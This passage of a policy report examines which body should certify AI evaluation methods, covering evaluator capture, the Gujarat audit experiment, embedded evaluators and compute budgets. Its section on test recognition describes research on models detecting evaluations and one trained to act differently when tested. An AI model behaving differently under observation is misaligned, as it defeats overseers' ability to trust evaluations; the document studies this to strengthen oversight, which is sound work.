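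A legislature could close that gap by requiring one named body to sign a decision on each method and to withdraw any method that failed. Each decision would state the context of use, the permitted tools, the known error and the events that would end the approval. The oversight board is a plausible choice because it would see every evaluator's work and notice when several of them got misleading results. But it might blame evaluators to avoid admitting that it had approved a bad test, so a separate institute should validate the methods and publish the results.

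Lawsuits could also hold IVOs to account, but the Great American AI Act draft would limit them. IVOs would be immune from suit except for wilful misconduct, so a victim could not sue one for carelessly choosing the wrong tools. Some protection may be necessary to persuade small firms to test frontier models at all, but this immunity would leave the licensing body's inspections as the main deterrent to carelessness.

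The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. A licence can have this effect if a court or regulator takes it as proof that the evaluator's method was sound.

### Shopping for an easy licence

If several authorities license evaluators, evaluators can apply to the least demanding one, and developers can then hire them. American banks could similarly choose between types of charter, each with its own supervisor, and supervisors depended on fees from the banks they oversaw. In March 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

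Supervisors can differ widely even when they apply the same rules. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because the schedule determined who examined each bank, the gap probably reflects differences between the supervisors rather than the banks.

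AI laws could create the same temptation. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but doesn't name anyone to judge whether they are, so a developer might offer its auditor's designation from California or Connecticut as proof. If one of those two states had lower standards than the other, evaluators would have a reason to apply there.

Competition between authorities can also be useful when nobody knows the best way to license evaluators. Connecticut can learn from five IVOs while California writes its criteria, and Virginia can study both. Fathom, the source of California's bill according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), argues in *Congressional Briefing* for a marketplace that rewards rigour and continuous improvement. That could work for customers who want to know whether a product is safe, but a developer that only needs to satisfy a law has less reason to pay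 for a demanding test.

A single federal licence would end the choice between licensing authorities, but it would also end state experiments and make a lax authority more harmful. Alternatively, states could issue licences but be required to meet a common minimum standard and inspect one another, much as national accreditation bodies do. The Federation of American Scientists' plan to assign auditors centrally would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, provided the pool excluded evaluators whose licences were easy to get.

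Any of these arrangements would work better with a common method. If every licensed evaluator had to use the debugger and the network scanner, a developer could still find a careless evaluator where licences are easy to get, but could not get approval for a version of the test that left those tools out.

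## Which judge can stay independent of developers and governments

A developer that looks for the state with the easiest licence is influencing its judge by choosing it. Choice is one of seven channels through which developers or governments can capture a body that certifies evaluation methods:

- Payment: a judge that earns its living from developers can lose business by being strict. Accredited laboratories and licensed evaluators are the most exposed, as when an accredited laboratory left fire-resistant boards out of its report on a paying customer's insulation.
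- Choice: a developer that picks its evaluator can pick a lenient one, even if someone else pays. Laboratories and licensed evaluators are again the most exposed.
- Access: a developer can decide which model version, logs and employees a judge sees. Every candidate faces this problem unless the law lets it demand evidence, as courts and the European Commission can.
- Publication: developers can seek cuts to a report, and governments can classify or stop it. This mostly affects evaluators under contract and government institutes.
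- Movement of staff: people who used to work for a developer, or hope to, may go easy on it. Standards committees include current employees, since industry supplies about half of the experts.
- Shared outlook: a judge that thinks like a developer's staff may go easy on their methods without feeling any pressure. Scientific panels and standards committees are the most exposed because they look for agreement among specialists.
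- Political control: ministers can cut a judge's budget, replace its head or change its job. Government institutes are the most exposed.

Most of the evidence on these channels comes from other industries. It is about people who check products or accounts, because few fields have a separate body that judges methods.

Whoever pays a judge often also chooses it. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many top-rated securities later collapsed in value. But the agencies also used poor models and shared the general optimism about house prices, so we can't tell from the crisis how much of the error came from payment.

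### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, in which the researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how private auditors checked factories' pollution.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and the average fee of about 24,000 rupees was too low to cover all the required measurements at most plants.

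The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 of them under the existing system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
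4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at some of the plants that stayed under the old system, to measure how honest its auditors were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

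The four changes reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to this figure, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

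The researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes because the same plants got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but in the second year no group of plants got the other three changes without it. The researchers also warn that back-checkers might have begun to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

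### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses and pays its evaluator gives the evaluator the same reason to be lenient, so the experiment supports taking both powers away from developers. It also suggests that developers will behave better only if the regulator acts on honest reports.

Random assignment is less useful with so few frontier developers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but a scheme with five developers and four evaluators would soon send an evaluator back to a company it had already tested. Learning how a frontier developer works also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. On the other hand, a regulator with only about ten assessments a year could repeat all of them instead of a fifth.

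A bigger difficulty is that AI evaluation has no independent instrument for checking results. The back-checkers in Gujarat used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, and the experiment treated their readings as the truth. Repeating the hypothetical hacking test would expose a fabricated result, but not a rule that allowed the wrong tools, as the example of the two accredited laboratories showed.

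To check the method, the regulator would need models whose abilities it already knew. It could mix password-locked models, described earlier, with ordinary ones without telling evaluators which were which. It could then pay evaluators for accuracy, as in Gujarat.

The same reforms could apply to the laboratories that validate methods. A central fund would pay them, an administrator would choose which laboratory studied which method, and a second laboratory would repeat each study. Nobody has tested whether this would make laboratories validate methods more honestly.

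### Boeing's certifiers

Aviation shows what can happen when a manufacturer's own employees check its product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved Boeing employees certify much of a new aircraft on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500.

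After the two crashes, a U.S. House committee obtained a survey Boeing had conducted in 2016. Of the certifiers who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that several certifiers knew about a simulator test of MCAS, the software that later pushed down the noses of both planes. In that test, a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay he considered catastrophic. The certifiers did not tell the FAA, and the rules did not require them to.

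This evidence is much weaker than an experiment. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, and the certifiers who answered may have differed from those who didn't. There is also no comparison aircraft that FAA staff certified entirely by themselves. Many planes certified through delegation have excellent safety records. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so independent certifiers might have missed the danger too.

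### Inspecting the auditors

Inspecting auditors may reduce the harm from having companies pay them, without ending the practice. Listed companies in the US still choose and pay the auditors that the PCAOB inspects. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. At the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. These figures can't show that inspections caused the improvement, because inspectors choose a different mix of audits each year.

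Differences between countries offer a better test. Some governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the US. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This supports inspection, although countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways.

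Inspectors can also leave for the firms they inspect. In 2015, the accounting firm KPMG began hiring PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let it improve those files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over the leaks and over cheating on training exams. A departing employee of an AI oversight board could do similar damage by telling a developer which hacking tasks were in a secret test.

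### Evaluators inside AI companies

Frontier developers are now letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised these evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

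On 18 September, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would be one of its evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The work includes testing models and their safeguards, and Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI.

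Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic defends the arrangement on the practical ground that there was no settled funding system. Waiting for one would have delayed the evaluations, but until there is one, Anthropic both chooses and pays the company that judges it.

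More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations published an open letter on the same day. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition about other business, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to Accenture's clients. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation work. This may keep the evaluators separate from the joint group, but Accenture benefits from the work of both.

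#### Who controls publication

By October, the promises about publication had led to a dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that an evaluator's staff would take secrets to a rival. This concern is reasonable because an evaluator with an employee's access might learn how a company trains its models. But information about training can also matter when judging a model's risks, and another person told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

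The proposed safeguards could weaken independence in other ways. One would have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which might discourage other staff from speaking frankly. Another would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but could make a small evaluator dependent on a single client.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which explains that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators are involved and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic says that some information must stay private because it could help malicious users or is commercially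 sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

METR already has a way of dealing with private evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, using a version that included five passages missing from the public one. METR tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions. Readers can see where they have to take METR's word, though they still can't check the evidence themselves.

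A right to publish doesn't stop a company from describing the findings selectively. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of an audit of HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, as an example of the problems that can arise when the audited company controls publication.

The argument for protecting trade secrets is weaker for evaluation methods, because outsiders can judge most of a hacking test without knowing how a company trained its model.

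#### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors credible partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord is less specific than Altman's promise. The company decided how much access to give, and no outside body could hold it to that promise.

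Apollo Research, one of the assessors, had set out its expectations beforehand in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The paper warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. Someone would still have to judge whether the test used to verify a claim was sound.

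The companies may try to influence that judgement too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body for the industry, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. They could contribute knowledge that few others have, but if they controlled the body, they could approve the tests they had to pass.

### Shared outlook

Rules about money would not stop evaluators from thinking like developers' staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, warns that this could create an ideological "monoculture". Evaluators may also be biased towards finding danger. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many people in the movement worry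 about catastrophic AI risks.

There is little direct evidence of how much a shared outlook affects AI evaluations. In a 2006 forensic study, Itiel Dror and colleagues showed each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had previously judged a match, but said the prints came from a famous case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their conclusion. The study is very small and concerns misleading information rather than professional culture, but it shows that expectations can change honest experts' judgments.

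Blind scoring is an easy precaution, since people who grade a hacking test don't need to know which company made the model. Blind scoring won't help if everyone agrees on the wrong tools, so a certifying body should also ask for criticism from people outside the evaluation field, such as those who investigate real attacks.

### Political control

Public funding makes a judge less dependent on developers but more dependent on government. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI staff have since reported informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the institute's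 independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for public bodies, so a change of mandate does not prove capture. There is no public evidence that either institute changed a test result for political reasons. But ministers have changed what the institutes study, and the administration paused CAISI's public reports. A method for measuring bias could therefore lose official backing without anyone finding a technical fault in it.

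American law used to offer a partial safeguard. In 1935, the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal except for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without giving such a reason, and she sued. The Federation of American Scientists expects the resulting decision, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), to help erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies.

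Congress could no longer count on fixed terms to protect the members of a federal commission that certified AI tests. A president who disliked a test result could threaten to replace the members who had approved the test. The loss of this protection makes less difference to CAISI, which never had it, and doesn't affect federal judges, who have life tenure.

Being a private body gives a certifier only limited protection from political pressure. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation, but the SEC removed its chair in 2021, and the next chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new leader. The clearinghouse the Federation of American Scientists proposes would be a federal body, so it would need some other defence.

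### Remedies

Pooled fees and assigned evaluators have the best evidence behind them because both were part of the Gujarat experiment. Kalkar and colleagues would legally require companies to pay into a fund but give them no say in running it. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block a repeat.

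The fees would have to be compulsory, so that the judge doesn't depend on developers' willingness to pay. Meta put an initial $130 million over six years into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss them, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the money. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would have a similar weakness, since companies would opt in to its fees. There are only about five frontier developers, so losing one could greatly reduce its budget.

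Rotation by itself looks weaker. Gujarat limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant, and false reports were still common. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. In AI, rotation would also mean losing evaluators' knowledge of a company's systems. Rotation would work better if an administrator chose each evaluator for a single, nonrenewable term of two or three years.

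Restrictions on side business and job moves would limit other ways developers can influence a judge. Kalkar and colleagues would stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as US law restricts the services auditors can sell to their clients. A waiting period before an official could join a developer would reduce the risk of another KPMG case, but it would also make recruitment harder because developers pay far more than governments. A one-year ban on working with the same tests may therefore be more realistic than a long ban on joining the industry.

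Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the oversight body the full report and publishing a standard statement of the scope, result and limitations. The company could object to the findings but not suppress them. The same rule should apply to governments, with an independent review of any decision to classify part of a report.

Fixed terms protect against political control only where the law limits dismissal, so in the US they may not be enough. Multi-year funding would make it harder to punish a certifying body through its budget. Recognition by several countries would also help, because a method could keep its approval elsewhere if one government withdrew it.

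Courts are the best protected overall from pressure by developers and governments, although the parties usually choose and pay the experts who explain the tests to the judge. Scientific panels are well protected from developers' money, but their members can still share developers' outlook. Licensed evaluators are poorly protected now, but their independence would improve the most if fees were compulsory and evaluators were assigned centrally.

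The table rates each candidate's exposure under current or typical arrangements. The ratings are judgements, and a question mark means there is little or no direct evidence.

| Candidate | Payment | Choice | Access | Publication | Staff | Outlook | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Low | Low | High if testing is voluntary | High | Medium? | Medium? | High |
| Standards bodies | High, through experts' employers | Medium | Medium? | Low for final texts | High | High? | Medium in the EU |
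| Accredited laboratories | High | High | High | High? | Medium? | Medium? | Low? |
| Scientific panels | Low | Low for developers | High | Low | Medium? | High? | Medium |
| Courts | Medium, through experts | Medium? | Low | Low | Low? | Low? | Low |
| Licensed evaluators | High without a pooled fund | High without assignment | High | High | High? | High? | Low? |
| Oversight board | Low if fees are compulsory | Medium where states compete | Medium? | Medium? | High | Medium? | High |

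## Which judge has the knowledge and access to assess a method

To assess a method, a certifying body needs knowledge of the hazard, experience testing models, and access to what developers and security agencies usually keep private. Courts are the best protected from outside pressure, but a judge who has never run an evaluation may not notice that a hacking test leaves out the network scanner.

### Five checks

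Before certifying a method, the body has to be able to check that:

1. the tasks represent the risk
2. the test draws out everything the model can do
3. the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test
4. the scoring is sound
5. the results predict what happens outside the test

The table shows what each kind of knowledge or access contributes. Ordinary access means using the model as a paying customer would. Internal access covers the model's weights, the activity inside its network, unreleased versions and training records.

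| Check | Published papers | Ordinary access | Internal access | Classified knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Describe known attacks | Adds little | Adds little | Needed for the methods of foreign intelligence services |
| Full ability | Suggest techniques to try | Enough to vary tools, computing budget and number of attempts | Needed for a version without refusal training | Needed only if the tasks are secret |
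| Test recognition | Show how often other models recognise tests | Enough to question the model or make the test more realistic | Needed to read or alter the model's internal activity | Rarely needed |
| Scoring | Enough to judge a published rule | Enough to rerun tasks and regrade the answers | Rarely needed | Needed if the answers are secret |
| Prediction | Enough if a good study exists | Enough for experiments with people using the model | Adds the developer's records of use and incidents | Adds reports of real attacks |

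Stein and colleagues also find that the access an auditor needs depends on the task. Similar models or sample data may be enough to develop a test, but adversarial testing may require internal access.

A body that relies on published papers will mostly read about weaker models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an audit of 4,766 papers on evaluating language models. The median paper tested models 10.85 points behind the frontier of its time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

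### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. For each transcript they read, the models answered up to five questions, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance.

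The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored higher than its predecessors.

An inexperienced judge could easily underestimate models' ability to recognize when they are being tested. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often models think about being tested when nobody asks, or whether they then act differently. The method also relies on models answering honestly.

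Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity during a test, and it behaved as it did with real users. Their work shows that the problem is possible and that access to a model's internals can help with it, but not that the problem is common.

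Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Newer models' reasoning doesn't, so reading it is no longer a reliable way to detect that recognition.

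Internal access gives a judge another source of evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It separated test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. This method doesn't depend on the model's honesty, though it isn't clearly better than asking the model. To find out whether recognizing the test had changed a model's score, however, a judge would have to alter the internal activity and rerun the test, as Hua and colleagues did.

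*A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A certifying body should be equally willing to withhold approval from a method when nobody can tell whether the method is fit for use.

### How far effort can move a score

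A model's score also depends on how much computing the tester lets it use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AISI study of this effect in six frontier models, using up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks and ten attempts per task. The models could use far more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow and submit answers repeatedly. In half the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right.

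| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

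The first two figures average over large differences between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Still, a judge can't use one rule of thumb for every test, because in the table ten times the usual budget helped a lot in mathematics, while hundreds of times the usual budget barely mattered in medicine.

The researchers also reused AISI's data on ten models that had attempted 71 hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the limit, gaining at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, so even these scores understate what the models could do with more. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of token budgets instead of at a single limit.

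Tools and prompts can make an even bigger difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. That gap is almost twice the one between 52% and 68% in the invented hacking test.

Anyone with ordinary access and enough money can run these checks. With 71 tasks, five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, testing one model could take almost 18 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million, that would cost about $36,000. A government institute could easily afford this, but a volunteer on a scientific panel couldn't.

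### Staff and budgets

Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges for frontier AI auditing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. That standard is probably too high for judging one method, since someone assessing a hacking test doesn't need to know how a company cools its data centres.

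Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff. They counted the people who did comparable work at American regulators, then scaled the numbers to the size of the US advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion.

| Field | Actual staff | Staff after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
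| Power grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Company accounts | under 30 | under 30 |

The estimate assumes that AI's risks and market stay comparable to those of the industries that public bodies inspect most closely. Its range is too wide to guide a budget. The scaling is also questionable, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, because an industry's size doesn't determine how many audits it needs. If AI revenue doubled but the number of frontier models stayed the same, this method would still double the estimated number of auditors needed.

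Certifying methods should take fewer people than auditing every model. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on a single threat may take up to 12 auditors. If a certifying body had a team of 12 for each of four threats (cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control), it would need 48 people, plus support staff.

CAISI couldn't fill those teams with its roughly 30 staff. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News. AISI has more than 90 staff, over three times as many as CAISI. It could fill four such teams, but it would have to take people away from testing models and doing research. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise funding for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

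The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. They include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so far fewer could validate a hacking test. The office is part of a larger Commission department, which makes its budget hard to compare with those of the other two.

Governments could share the work, but they have published few joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines three that the international network of AI institutes ran between November 2024 and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and the researchers found no later published test.

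### Where the expertise comes from

AISI's knowledge comes partly from the companies it tests. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic also gave it a version of Mythos Preview, which McFadyen and colleagues included in their data on hacking. A university laboratory would have needed a similar arrangement to include that version, and AISI depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the next one.

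CAISI has turned to a private company, Scale AI, for help. In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, a test of how AI models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of risks, while Scale contributed experience in building evaluations. Experts prepared 600 questions, which Scale kept private so that models could not learn them in advance. Scale then tested about 30 models, and the best answered around 67% correctly.

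DualChem uses written questions to estimate how much a model could help a novice, but a model that answers them well may not be able to help someone make a chemical. A judge would want a study comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. Scale worked on DualChem and also sells evaluation services, so someone else should decide whether DualChem is good enough for regulators to use.

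Security agencies have knowledge that no private company can supply. The NSA may know which tools foreign hackers use, but it can't publish the evidence, while a scientific panel can publish everything it considers but may never see that evidence. A judge that relies on secret evidence may therefore make a better decision, but outsiders have less reason to trust it.

None of the candidates can do all five checks alone. AISI comes closest, because it has people who run difficult evaluations and works with Britain's cyber-defence agency. The AI Office has a legal right to internal access that AISI lacks, but has had much less time to learn how to use that access. Licensed evaluators and specialist laboratories can have excellent technical skills, but their contracts usually limit what they see. Standards committees can draw on developers' experience but don't normally test frontier models themselves.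 A court can order a company to hand over logs or a version of its model without refusal training, if someone tells the judge what to ask for.

### Secure access and borrowed experts

Outside experts could examine private evidence without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to see, but the auditors would have to trust the summary.

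OpenAI is trying a version of this. According to Mowshowitz, six people from Apollo Research are to work inside the company for four months. In the first stage, they will have access to selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data and monitoring records. They can also talk to researchers and run their own tests. Chiodo, who argues that auditors given a million documents can't get anything done, would approve of letting them talk to researchers.

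The terms make those conversations less useful as public evidence. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A certifying body would need at least the right to do the same, because otherwise nobody could tell a thorough check from an incomplete one.

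Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A method that works on a finished model may also be unsuitable for one still in training, so the certificate should specify the stage of development it covers.

For the hacking test, secure access could be much narrower. Two experts could run the 48 failed tasks on a version of the model without refusal training, and publish how many it solved without revealing its methods. But two experts might miss something. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to give access to several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

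Secondments could help a panel or a court that has authority but little experience. An AISI researcher might spend six months with a scientific panel designing a validation study, then go back to testing models. Institute staff already work with outsiders on research, and two AISI researchers helped lead *EvalDetectBench*. But secondments don't add to the number of experts, and if CAISI lent three people, it would lose a tenth of its staff.

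Developers could also lend staff, who would know the most about how their company's models behave. But like former employees on a panel, these staff shouldn't vote on the method. Outside evaluators also have a conflict of interest if they hope for access to the next model, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

### Validating a method on open models

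Some of these problems disappear if researchers develop the method on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Stein and colleagues recommend that evaluators do this and then transfer their tests to closed models. A university could remove an open model's refusal training, read its internal activity and publish every log. Another team could repeat the work years later on exactly the same model.

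Some of what researchers learned would carry over to a stronger closed model. An impossible task is faulty whichever model attempts it, and so is a scoring program that marks failures as successes. Human graders should also agree nearly as often, unless the stronger model's answers are harder to judge.

A computing budget that lets a weaker model reach its best performance may be too small for a stronger one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones.

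Researchers also can't assume that a closed model will miss the clues that an open one missed. In Li and colleagues' study, the four open models had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the best closed model. Questions that detected recognition well in one model could do little better than chance in another. Stronger models may also find ways to cheat that weaker ones didn't, so scoring that worked on open models still needs checking on stronger ones.

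Prediction is the hardest part to transfer. Suppose every open model scores below the hacking test's 60% threshold. Researchers could show that these models give attackers little help, but they couldn't say how often the test misses a dangerous model, because they wouldn't have tried it on any.

A validation on open models is therefore good evidence about the test's construction but much weaker evidence about its results on a stronger model. Testing several generations of open models would help researchers see whether the errors grow as models improve. Someone with access to the closed model would then have to run a smaller study on a sample of the tasks, trying larger budgets, better tools and a version of the model without refusal training.

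If three open models stop improving after 2 million tokens, the certifying body might approve the hacking test with a limit of 5 million. A new closed model might then score 57% at that limit and 66% with 50 million tokens. If the threshold for extra safeguards falls between those scores, the developer could skip the safeguards even though the model can pass the threshold with more tokens. The certificate should therefore name the strongest model on which anyone has checked the method, and require a new check before a regulator relies on it for a stronger model.

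## Which judge can keep pace with the models

A certificate that must be rechecked for each stronger model only works if a judge can finish the check before the next model arrives. A test of frontier AI can stop being useful in under a year, and most of the candidate judges take longer than that to reach a decision.

### How long decisions take

| Judge | Decision | Typical or recent time |
|---|---|---|
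| Government institute | Result of a test before release | Up to 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409 |
| Accreditor | A laboratory's first ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | Often six months to a year |
| Scientific panel | One reporting cycle | About 12 months between the two International AI Safety Reports |
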